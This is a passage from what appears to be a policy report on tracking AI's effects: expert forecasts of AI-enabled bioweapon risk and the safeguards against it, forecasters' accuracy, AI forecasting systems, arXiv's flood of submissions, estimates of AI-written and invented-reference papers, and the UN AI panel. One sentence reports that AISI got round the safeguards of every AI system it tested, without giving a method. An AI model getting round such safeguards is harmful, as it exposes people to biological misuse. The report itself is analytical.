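| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards on models were closed weights and protection against jailbreaks. The safeguards on DNA orders were laws in the major economies requiring suppliers to screen customers and their orders. In the influenza scenario, the experts expected the two together to remove about nine-tenths of the extra risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). This is probably the most useful result for a legislator, but it assumes that the safeguards work roughly as the experts imagined. AISI has found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested, and anyone relying on the 0.4% forecast would have to allow for that.

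Most participants expected that AI would not match top virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also gained a second ability, answering long questions about biological threats.

The experts' estimate does not appear to have risen to 1.5%. In the institute's next survey on the subject, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people, most of them biosecurity experts or superforecasters, for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median was again 0.3%, even though they had widened the definition to include outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The panel was different, and some members may not have known about o3's result. Others may have decided that a test a model could pass so early was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought.

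More generally, conditional forecasts don't isolate the effect of the condition. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post based on talks with staff at the institute, illustrates this with an election. A party may win because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after its victory doesn't show that the party caused it. Similarly, if AI matches top virologists by early 2026, it will have advanced quickly in general, so some of the jump from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect other abilities that participants expected to arrive at the same time. The safeguard estimates have the opposite problem, since governments that pass strict screening laws may also be better prepared for epidemics in other ways.

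### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people who work on policy. About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions. The surveys are meant to be monthly, though the eighth began only in April 2026. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys and explained their answers, so readers can see why their forecasts differ.

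The second survey, from August and September 2025, covered AI in science. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the results for 277 experts.

| Question | By or in 2027 | By or in 2030 | By or in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs | 1.6% | 5% | 25% |
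| Share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that engage with AI | Not asked | About 30% | Not asked |

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, of which people had solved one. A quarter of the experts put the chance of AI success on them by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Optimists pointed to AI's results in mathematics competitions and to a remark by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Pessimists thought that today's language models could recombine known techniques but not produce the new concepts that a proof would need.

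Experts expected the share of papers engaging with AI to grow from 3% in 2022 to about 30% by 2030. A tenth of them thought it would exceed 70%, and another tenth thought it would stay below 10%. Some forecasts were low because the question relies on abstracts, and several panellists expected AI to become so ordinary that authors would stop mentioning it there.

Superforecasters were more optimistic than experts about drugs, with a median forecast of 45% for 2040, although on most questions they expected slightly less progress than the experts did. Pessimists about drugs stressed that approval takes more than ten years and that AI-discovered drugs had done well in phase 1 trials but not clearly in phase 2.

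Murphy and colleagues calculate that disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%. Two ministers who each consulted a different one of these experts could therefore get very different forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, so choosing an adviser from a particular profession wouldn't solve the problem.

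LEAP is a good source of forecasts but has done less monitoring than its name suggests, because most questions in each survey are new. In April 2026, the panel was asked a question from an earlier survey for the first time. The question was how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the groups.

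### How the forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and joined LEAP in August 2025, so he was also assessing his own forecasts. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests assuming that whatever company leaders say will happen in six months will take six to 18.

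The table combines his figures with the institute's.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on the FrontierMath benchmark | Median LEAP expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
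| Large effects on economic growth and jobs | Most forecasters: none by now | None so far |
| Novices with AI who complete Active Site's three laboratory tasks | Median forecaster: 27% | 5.2% |

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, though formal validation could take several years. He had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027, and LEAP's experts had given 10%. The question might still formally resolve as "no" for 2027 because, as several panellists had noted, the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award.

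The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an update on when AI will reach broad human ability, had a similar problem. It was published in June and reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. One question used a stricter version of METR's task-length measure, which counts tasks that a model completes in 80% of attempts rather than half. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

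The same panel gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. The institute's definition requires an AI system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This demanding definition may help explain why the date is so late despite the results in mathematics, since slow progress in a single occupation could delay AGI for years. The question also resolves only when more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that AGI exists, so they are forecasting their own future opinion, which may lag behind the technology.

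Forecasts in such surveys depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two milestones sound similar, but the second also requires employers to adopt the machines.

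### Why the panels were too slow

Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for present circumstances. This works well in politics, where most things stay the same from one month to the next. Metaculus tells its AI forecasting systems to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". Only one Millennium Prize Problem had been solved in 25 years, so a forecaster using this method in 2025 would have given AI a low chance of solving another within a year or two. Extrapolating from the rapid improvement in AI would have produced a more accurate forecast.

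Todd identifies two mistakes in his own early forecasts. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one because he didn't know whether the 2024 speed-up in AI progress would last. He also underestimated small gains in low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and three more doublings would take a model to 32%, while a forecaster who expected two more points each time would predict only 10%.

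Some of the error was about current capabilities rather than future progress. On the virologists' test, for example, o3 matched the best team so soon after the survey that participants had evidently misjudged how close existing models were. Organisers could reduce this kind of error by running the relevant tests immediately before a survey and showing all participants the results.

The laboratory trial is the main exception to the pattern. Forecasters there expected far too much from AI, and the superforecasters were more accurate because they were more cautious. Their median for the group with AI was 16%, against 40% for the virologists, who knew the work best. With groups of 17 to 30 people, that ordering could be partly luck. Still, the results suggest that panels have underestimated how fast models improve and overestimated how much a given model helps an inexperienced person in the lab.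 A policymaker who shifted every AI forecast a few years earlier would correct the first error but make the second worse.

The forecasters' record may be less bad than it looks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was nearly exact for FrontierMath (40% against 40.7%) and fairly close on most other benchmarks, though it was 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Forecasts about AI also tend to go wrong together. If general progress is faster than expected, the forecasts for mathematics, coding and revenue will all be too low, so ten misses may amount to only one or two independent mistakes. This is a fair defence of the forecasters' method, but a funder who relied on all ten forecasts would still have planned for ten wrong outcomes.

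### AI systems as forecasters

Convening a panel of 46 experts takes months, while AI systems can now answer the same kind of question in minutes. On short-term questions, these systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Metaculus compares the two by giving the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, without showing the AI systems the professionals' answers.

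In summer 2026 the professional forecasters finished ahead of the AI systems by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The test shows only that any remaining difference was too small to detect, although the result is often called a tie. The gap had been 1.25 points in the spring and 20 points a year before that. The spring data, from 99 shared questions, were compatible with anything from a lead of almost 5 points for the professionals to one of more than 2 points for the AI systems. Professionals took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone separately, so some individuals are still better than any single AI system.

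Other comparisons have had similar results. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, for the first time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew its conclusion in July from the institute's own benchmark, though the superforecasters in that comparison had last answered questions in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result and says that AI has not equalled superforecasters in the company's client work. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, and it admits that its sample is small.

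A more technical objection is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for some questions, so a system could do well by copying it. *The copier line* found that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they had been shown, and that none had demonstrably beaten it. Questions about AI in science often have no market price to copy.

The harder problem for monitoring is that AI forecasters have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The institute's staff say that telling a system to assume rapid progress doesn't help, because it raises all its estimates without working out what would follow. The AI systems of 2025 were also notably worse at conditional questions, which safeguards depend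 on. The institute is preparing a new test of conditional forecasting. It is also using a computer strategy game to study cause and effect, because researchers can reload a game, change one decision and see what happens.

AI forecasters are still useful when questions need to be asked repeatedly. A monitor could put the same 50 questions to several systems every week, then ask a human panel about the few where the forecasts changed suddenly. Adding more systems doesn't necessarily help. In Metaculus's summer round, the ten best systems did almost as well as the professionals, but when Wilson combined all 274, the result was 12 points worse than the professionals'.

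### Can anyone forecast a rare disaster?

Scoring works when events happen often enough to compare with the forecasts, but epidemics that kill 100,000 people are too rare. The chance of seeing no such epidemic in ten years is 97% if the true yearly risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%. Ten years without one would therefore be only slight evidence for the lower figure, and the Brier scores of the two forecasts for any one of those years would differ by about 0.0002.

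The estimates vary widely. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, so the middle half of the panel spans a 200-fold range. Most people have no experience telling a 1-in-300 chance from a 1-in-3,000 chance, and the median is probably not meaningful to the nearest tenth of a percentage point.

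One possible remedy is to trust the people who do best on related questions that resolve soon. Parry and colleagues tried something like this by selecting the 15 forecasters who had predicted the laboratory trial most accurately. Their median forecast for the outbreak was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters. Their answers were spread almost as widely as the full group's, so doing well on the trial evidently didn't lead people to agree about the larger risk.

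After forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's answers, their estimates were noticeably closer together, and the median fell to 0.2%. As in any Delphi exercise, some of this change may reflect conformity rather than learning. But 30 of the 65 who answered again left their estimates unchanged, so not everyone was following the group.

Even shaky estimates can help decide which option is better. Taken at face value, the forecasts in the 2025 study imply that the safeguards would cut the yearly risk in the influenza scenario by 0.85 percentage points. For an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths, that would save an expected 850 or more lives a year. If the experts were ten times too pessimistic, it would still save at least 85. A government could compare either number with the cost of screening DNA orders, and the screening might be worthwhile in both cases. The Forecasting Research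 Institute has since asked LEAP about topics from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, including catastrophes caused by AI and smaller harmful incidents. The smaller incidents should be more common, which would give scorers more outcomes to check forecasts against.

### From a forecast to a trigger

Sarma and colleagues argue that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions, such as how the risk would differ with and without a new law, and triggers tied to observable events. One of their examples is an AI system that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, at which point planners who had assumed slow progress would have to revise their plans.

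A trigger can depend on a measurement or a forecast. A measured trigger suits actions that take effect quickly. For instance, a company could agree that if a model matches the best virologists in a test, it will release the model only with stronger filters. Slow actions need to start earlier, based on a forecast. If a DNA screening law takes two years to pass and enforce, a legislature that waits for the test result will be two years late.

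For actions that take a long time, the probability at which to start depends on the costs. Suppose a mathematics funder would need to rewrite its rules on credit and refereeing if AI began solving famous problems. Preparing early would cost £100,000, and being unprepared would cost £1 million. If preparation avoids the whole loss, it is worth starting once the probability reaches 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 10%. In November 2025, the institute published the LEAP experts' forecast of 10% for a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. That forecast now looks far too low, but a funder using this rule would still have started preparing ten months before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution.

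The margin was narrow, however, and a funder with a 15% threshold would not have acted. Because panels have often expected AI abilities to arrive later than they did, it would be sensible to set forecast triggers somewhat lower than the costs alone suggest, and to back each one with a trigger based on measurements that applies whatever the panel thinks.

Someone also has to be able to take the measurement. Another example in the RAND study is the point at which AI systems do more than half of AI research. Only the AI companies can observe this directly, and they have commercial reasons not to disclose it. The virology test was a better choice because SecureBio, an outside body, could run it. If the institute had relied on the panel's dates and not tested o3, its readers would have kept expecting the ability to arrive after 2030, even though people were already using a model that had it.

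## Measuring AI use in scientific papers

The trials and most of the risk forecasts described so far concern misuse rather than harm to science itself. Such harm shows up mainly in published papers. In 2026 the most visible sign of strain was at arXiv, a free online repository where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post preprints.

### The flood at arXiv

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of new limits, adds that the latest month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) puts the number of volunteer moderators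 at 150 to 300, so each had roughly five to nine new papers a day, weekends included.

Growth also sped up during the year. Submissions from January to September were 30% higher than in the same months of 2025, but submissions in September alone were about 55% higher, based on the research institute Data & Society's figure of about 26,000 for September 2025.

More papers are not necessarily harmful, since AI may help good scientists write up results they would otherwise have left unpublished. The moderators' reports are more worrying. Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaints about "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies split into several articles, and dense AI-written text. One moderator's example was a four-page paper with fifty subsections, some of them empty. Moderators can reject a paper like that at a glance, but fluent papers with no substance take longer because good prose is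 no longer a reliable sign of good work.

arXiv's rejection rate has climbed since 2023, and CERN Courier reports that the number of papers held back for review has climbed faster still. For monitoring quality, these figures are probably more useful than the submission count, although both would also rise if moderators simply became stricter.

arXiv has tightened its rules several times. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output that they have plainly not checked, such as invented references. ETV Bharat (2026) explains that a moderator has to flag the paper and a section chair has to confirm the evidence. Since 1 October, each submitter has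 been limited to two papers a month and three under consideration at once.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, defends the cap by saying that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and delay everyone else's by days or weeks. Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteers' spare time now determines how much science enters the record, even though a researcher with AI tools may get from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the cap by having members take turns submitting, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper.

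Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October. That is 4% more than in September, or about 1% more per day, since October is a day longer. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap, so one month's total can't show that it failed. The cap also makes future figures harder to interpret. If a co-author submits someone's third paper, the number of papers per submitter falls although nobody has written less. arXiv would need to count papers per author to tell whether people are writing less.

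Even simple counts of papers can mislead. Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, searched arXiv for papers in theoretical particle physics and found 1,137 for January, up 73% in a year. A reader pointed out that the search might be using the date of each paper's latest revision. Authors had since revised many of the older papers, which moved them to later months. By original submission date, the increase was 13%, from 544 to 617.

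### Estimating AI-written text from word counts

Submission figures don't show how many authors wrote with AI. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, estimated this from 15.1 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They borrowed the idea from studies of the COVID-19 pandemic that compared the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. For words, it works like this:

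1. Count the share of each year's abstracts that contain a given word.
2. Project the share for 2024 from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect. If the share was rising, assume that it kept rising at the same rate. If it was falling, assume that it stayed at the 2022 level, which keeps the estimate cautious.
3. Subtract the expected share from the observed share.
4. Treat the gap as a lower bound on the share of abstracts that authors wrote or edited with AI.

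For a word that was becoming more common, the projection is:

expected 2024 share = 2022 share + 2 × (2022 share − 2021 share)

The share of abstracts containing the word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher in 2024 than expected, so authors had probably used AI on at least 5.2% of that year's abstracts. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected, but it is so rare that its gap in percentage points is small.

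*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), a follow-up study involving two members of the team, uses the word "these" as an example. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained it, compared with the 33% expected from the 2018 to 2022 trend. The 17-point gap implies that at least 17% of abstracts were written with AI assistance.

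The bound can be tighter, because AI can add "these" only to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise lack it. Even if every AI-edited abstract contained the word, AI must have edited at least 17 ÷ 67, or 25%, of abstracts. In reality some AI-edited abstracts don't contain it, so the true share is higher. If 80% of them did, for example, the share would be 17 ÷ (80 − 33), or 36%. But nobody can observe the actual percentage directly, because it depends on which models scientists use and what they ask for.

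Combining words catches more papers. Kobak and colleagues built one set of 291 rare words and another of ten common ones, including "crucial", "notably" and "insights". The sets shared no words but gave almost the same result, 13.6% and 13.4%. Their final lower bound for 2024 was 13.5%, or at least 200,000 papers a year. Four words about COVID-19 produced a gap only half as large at their peak in 2021.

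The words that spread in 2024 were nearly all style words, mostly verbs and adjectives, whereas nearly all the new vocabulary during the pandemic concerned the subject of the research, such as "remdesivir". A new disease or research trend would not explain the spread of style words.

### From 13.5% to 89%

Holzwarth and colleagues turned the lower bound into an estimate. They chose sets of words so common in AI-edited text that the unknown share, the share of AI-edited papers containing at least one of the words, should be close to 100%. They applied this method to the full text of 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers.

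| Part of the paper | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Methods | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% |
| Discussion | 14% | 43% | 68% | 78% |
| Full paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The new method puts AI use in abstracts from 2024 at 31%, more than twice the earlier lower bound. The two estimates use different collections of papers, but most of the increase probably comes from the change of method. Anyone tracking AI use who switches methods has to recalculate the estimates for earlier years, as with a change of benchmark.

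The 89% is the share of papers that showed signs of AI somewhere in the text. One paragraph polished with AI is enough for a paper to count, so longer papers are more likely to count. In December, 68% of random 255-word passages from discussion sections showed signs of AI, compared with 32% from methods sections. These figures do not show that the research was bad or that AI wrote whole papers.

The estimate depends on knowing how people would write today without AI, which gets harder to know every year. At least one word from a fixed set appeared in 83% of papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025. If 83% of papers written without AI would still contain one of these words, the formula gives (95 − 83) ÷ (100 − 83), or 71%. Holzwarth and colleagues get 68% because they allow for the earlier trend. But if scientists have picked up some of these words from reading AI text, and 88% of unaided papers would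 now contain one, the estimate drops to (95 − 88) ÷ (100 − 88), or 58%. Other scientists avoid the telltale words, which tends to make the estimate too low.

Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. This is a good check of the arithmetic, but they gave the simulation the correct figures for human writing. The test therefore couldn't show what happens when those figures are wrong, which is the assumption most likely to fail.

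Comparisons between countries need even more caution. The estimate for 2025 is 85% for South Korea, 82% for China and 28% for the United Kingdom. Part of the gap is surely real, because researchers who write in a second language have more to gain from AI editing. But Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may also be better at deleting words that sound artificial, which hides their use of AI. A university that treated these figures as a measure of misconduct would mostly be penalising people for their first language.

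Methods that train on AI-written samples can give different results depending on how the samples were produced. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two teams that studied abstracts of computer science preprints from early 2024. One estimated that 35% involved AI and the other estimated 18%. The estimates differed largely because the teams had used different models and prompts to produce their samples.

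### Asking researchers

Surveys can detect AI use that leaves no trace in a paper's wording, if people answer honestly. Holzwarth and colleagues list ten surveys about using AI for tasks that would change a manuscript's text. In the 2023 surveys, between 20% and 27% of respondents reported such use. In a survey of 5,229 researchers in spring 2024, 28% said they had edited a paper with AI and 8% said they had used it for a first draft. By mid-2025, over 70% of respondents to a survey by the publisher Wiley said they used AI for help with writing, though at most 557 people answered that question.

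The surveys show a clear rise in AI use since 2023, but part of it may come from differences in who was surveyed and what they were asked. Among 226 medical researchers in 2024, for example, only 8% reported using AI for revision and editing.

Recent surveys roughly match the results of Holzwarth and colleagues, who find this reassuring, but the match is weaker evidence than it appears because surveys measure the share of researchers who use AI and text analysis measures the share of papers. If 28% of researchers edit with AI and three researchers work independently on a draft, the chance that at least one uses AI is 1 − 0.72³, or 63%. A survey result of 28% could therefore be consistent with AI text in well over half of papers, even if every respondent told the truth.

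### Papers about AI

A third count gives much lower numbers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, found about 80,150 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2025, up 26% from 63,547 the year before. They made up 8.8% of papers in earth science, 6.5% in the life sciences and 5.8% in the physical sciences. In 2010 the share was below 1% in each field.

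AI-related papers use or discuss AI in the research, such as a study that predicts floods with a neural network. A paper on bird migration that was merely edited with ChatGPT wouldn't count. This explains how AI-related papers can make up 6.5% of the life sciences while most biomedical papers show signs of AI writing. The EU's planned uptake indicators would mainly capture AI-related papers.

The median forecast from experts on the LEAP panel was that about 30% of papers in three fields would engage with AI by 2030. If the number of AI-related papers kept growing by 26% a year, as in the AI Index figures, and total output stayed level, their share in the natural sciences would rise from 6.8% to about 22% by then. The definitions differ, so this doesn't show that the panel was wrong, but its forecast implies that growth will speed up.

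### Counting references that don't exist

AI models sometimes invent references. Because readers can check whether a cited paper exists, this is one of the few kinds of damage that people can count across millions of papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (preprints mainly in social science and law) and PubMed Central (journal articles).

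Zhao and colleagues first searched for each title in two large databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove references to things like news articles and to correct titles that the software had misread, and searched for the rest in Google Scholar. Some genuine references still had no match because of typing errors or obscure sources. They therefore used the unmatched rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. Like the word counts, this method gives a rate for a large collection of papers but can't prove whether a particular reference was invented.

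By August 2025 the share of references that were invented was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. arXiv papers in the study had about 30 references each, so 0.39% means roughly one invented reference for every eight or nine papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references across the four collections for the whole of 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued. The true number of faulty references is probably higher, since the study doesn't count real papers cited for claims they don't contain.

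Few papers have mostly invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1. This complicates Dietterich's account that a small group of authors causes most of the trouble. He may be right about worthless papers, but careless use of AI occurs in small amounts across many otherwise ordinary papers, and a limit of two papers a month won't reduce it.

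Existing checks catch only some invented references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected and found that the share of invented references had reached 2.2% by August 2025, far above the rate in accepted papers. But an estimated 78.8% of invented references still got past the moderators. The team also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions, which still contained 85.3% of the invented references. Journals could fix this with little effort, because software can look up every cited title before an editor reads the paper.

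If journals do that, the count will become less useful for monitoring. Authors would run the same software before submitting and remove any invented references, whether or not they had read the papers they cite. The rate is a good sign of carelessness mainly because authors haven't yet had much reason to keep it low.

### More papers, and perhaps narrower attention

Zhao and colleagues also found that authors who cited invented papers had published much less than others in the same field before 2023 but had caught up by 2025. Their output had grown 1.33 times as much as that of the others in PubMed Central, 1.93 times as much on arXiv, 2.22 times on bioRxiv and 3.13 times on SSRN. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a separate study of two million preprints that also links AI to more submissions.

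The comparison can't establish that AI doubled these people's productivity. Somebody who writes ten papers in 2025 has more chances to include an invented reference than somebody who writes one, so selecting people by invented references favours those who wrote more that year. Many of the people selected were also early in their careers, when output normally grows fast. The team matched papers by date and field and repeated the analysis with another comparison group, which helps, but neither step removes the selection bias.

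A better study would follow similar researchers from before they had access to AI. A university that could afford licences for only half of its laboratories in the first year could choose those laboratories at random, as in the trials with novices, then compare the two groups' papers, citations and corrections two years later.

Citations may also be concentrating on prominent researchers. Real scientists named in invented references had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable genuine references. The genuine references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent researchers. If AI search tools keep recommending the same famous names, less-known work will get less attention even when every reference is real. However, inexperienced authors may always have cited famous researchers more. Comparing their reference lists from before and after 2023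 would help separate the two explanations.

Data on who gets cited is only indirect evidence of which topics scientists study. Stanford HAI reports that the clearest AI breakthroughs across the sciences came in fields that already had good data, the same pattern the 480-model study found in biology. This could draw researchers away from topics with little data, or it could add new work without reducing the old. To find out, a monitor would have to sort papers into the same topics every year and check whether topics with little data lose papers as well as share. Repository rules can also distort these counts. SocArXiv, a social science repository, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026). Anyone tracking topics there would have seen an apparent collapse of interest in AI.

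### Disclosure and the other measures

The simplest way to measure AI use would be to count authors' own disclosures. arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it, but few seem to disclose it. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's library describes a 2025 report in which up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of AI use, but only two of a random sample of 200 papers disclosed it. The disclosure rate was 1% if all 200 showed signs of AI use, or nearer 5% if the sample was drawn from the whole collection, since about 44 of the papers would then have involved AI. Either way, counting disclosures would have missed almost all of the use.

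A rising rate of AI disclosure could mean that more scientists use AI, that a journal has started requiring disclosure on its submission form, or that scientists are less embarrassed to admit using AI. The rate also may not distinguish between different uses, since a mathematician who got an idea for a proof from a model and a doctor who used one to correct grammar might both tick "yes".

| Method | What it counts | What it misses | What can change the result without any change in use |
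|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | Papers with AI-like wording | AI used for ideas, code or analysis; carefully edited text | People adopting or avoiding AI's favourite words |
| Surveys | People who say they use AI | Use that people hide or forget | Different questions or respondents |
| Disclosure | Papers whose authors report AI use | Undisclosed use | New rules or forms |
| Reference checks | Cited papers that don't exist | Real papers cited wrongly | Authors checking titles with software |
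| AI-related papers | Research that uses or discusses AI | AI used only for writing | Authors no longer mentioning AI |

Word frequencies are currently the best of these methods for tracking AI writing, because they cover millions of papers and don't depend on anyone's honesty. They will probably become less reliable as human and AI styles converge. They also don't detect when a scientist gets a hypothesis from a model and writes it up alone, a use that may matter more for science. Surveys and disclosure are the only methods in the table that can measure that use.

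The methods would be more useful together. A journal could take 1,000 recent papers, ask their authors in confidence what they had used AI for, and run the word analysis on the same papers. Comparing the results would show what share of AI use leaves no trace in the text, and repeating the comparison every year would show whether that share was growing.

### What each group would have to share

Repositories have the most up-to-date data. Within a day, arXiv has a record of how many papers have arrived, who submitted them, and which ones moderators held or rejected. It could publish these figures every month by field, using original submission dates, without naming anyone. Rejected manuscripts are especially valuable, because researchers who see only accepted papers can't tell whether authors have improved or moderators have become stricter. Zhao and colleagues, who include arXiv's founder,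 Paul Ginsparg, were able to study its rejected papers, but most researchers don't have that access.

Publishers could release the same figures for journals, along with totals from their disclosure forms. Holzwarth and colleagues used only open-access papers with a standard set of sections, which reduced 7.1 million articles to 1.6 million before they selected by year. Publishers could cover subscription articles without releasing them by running the same published code on their own archives and reporting the totals. They would also need to agree on one disclosure form, with separate boxes for language editing, drafting, code, analysis and ideas.

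Funders' records of applications, including rejected ones, could show a year or two before published papers do whether research topics are narrowing. Funders could also pay for repeating the same measurement every year and for attempts to reproduce a random sample of AI-assisted results. In *AI, science and the UK–EU relationship at the Royal Society*, a set of notes from a meeting with the European Commission, Madhavapeddy (2026) points out that few academics build a career on replication and suggests that learned societies could host it.

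Researchers know which tools they used and for what, but they are unlikely to say so if it counts against them. Madhavapeddy favours voluntary, machine-readable disclosure so that reviewers can decide which papers need the most attention. That would help overworked reviewers, but fewer people will disclose if doing so leads to a slower or harsher review. Journals could avoid this by collecting the detailed answers after accepting or rejecting a paper and publishing only the totals.

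## International expert reports on AI

Ministers don't have time to read every laboratory trial, forecast and model test, so governments ask groups of experts to read them and write a shared assessment. Two groups now do this for AI internationally. One is a United Nations panel that published a preliminary report in July 2026. The other writes the International AI Safety Report, a series that governments requested at the Bletchley summit in 2023. Both groups judge which findings to trust and identify where researchers disagree and what is still unknown, but they don't test AI models themselves.

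### How the UN chose its panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Under its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel is to summarise existing research once a year without telling governments what to do, and it can't cover military uses of AI.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call that autumn, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. After the review, he recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026. Their three-year terms end in February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International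 Scientific Panel*.

No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't serve. The 40 members have 37 nationalities between them. This brings in people from countries that buy AI rather than build it, whose experience most other assessments neglect. But only four members are American or Chinese, although companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

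UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the appointments. According to the Inquirer, the US representative said that authoritarian regimes might influence such bodies and complained that the selection had not been transparent. The complaint about transparency has some substance. The UN has explained its criteria, which include expertise, geography and gender balance, but the FAQ doesn't show how the reviewers weighed them when narrowing 2,600 names to 40.

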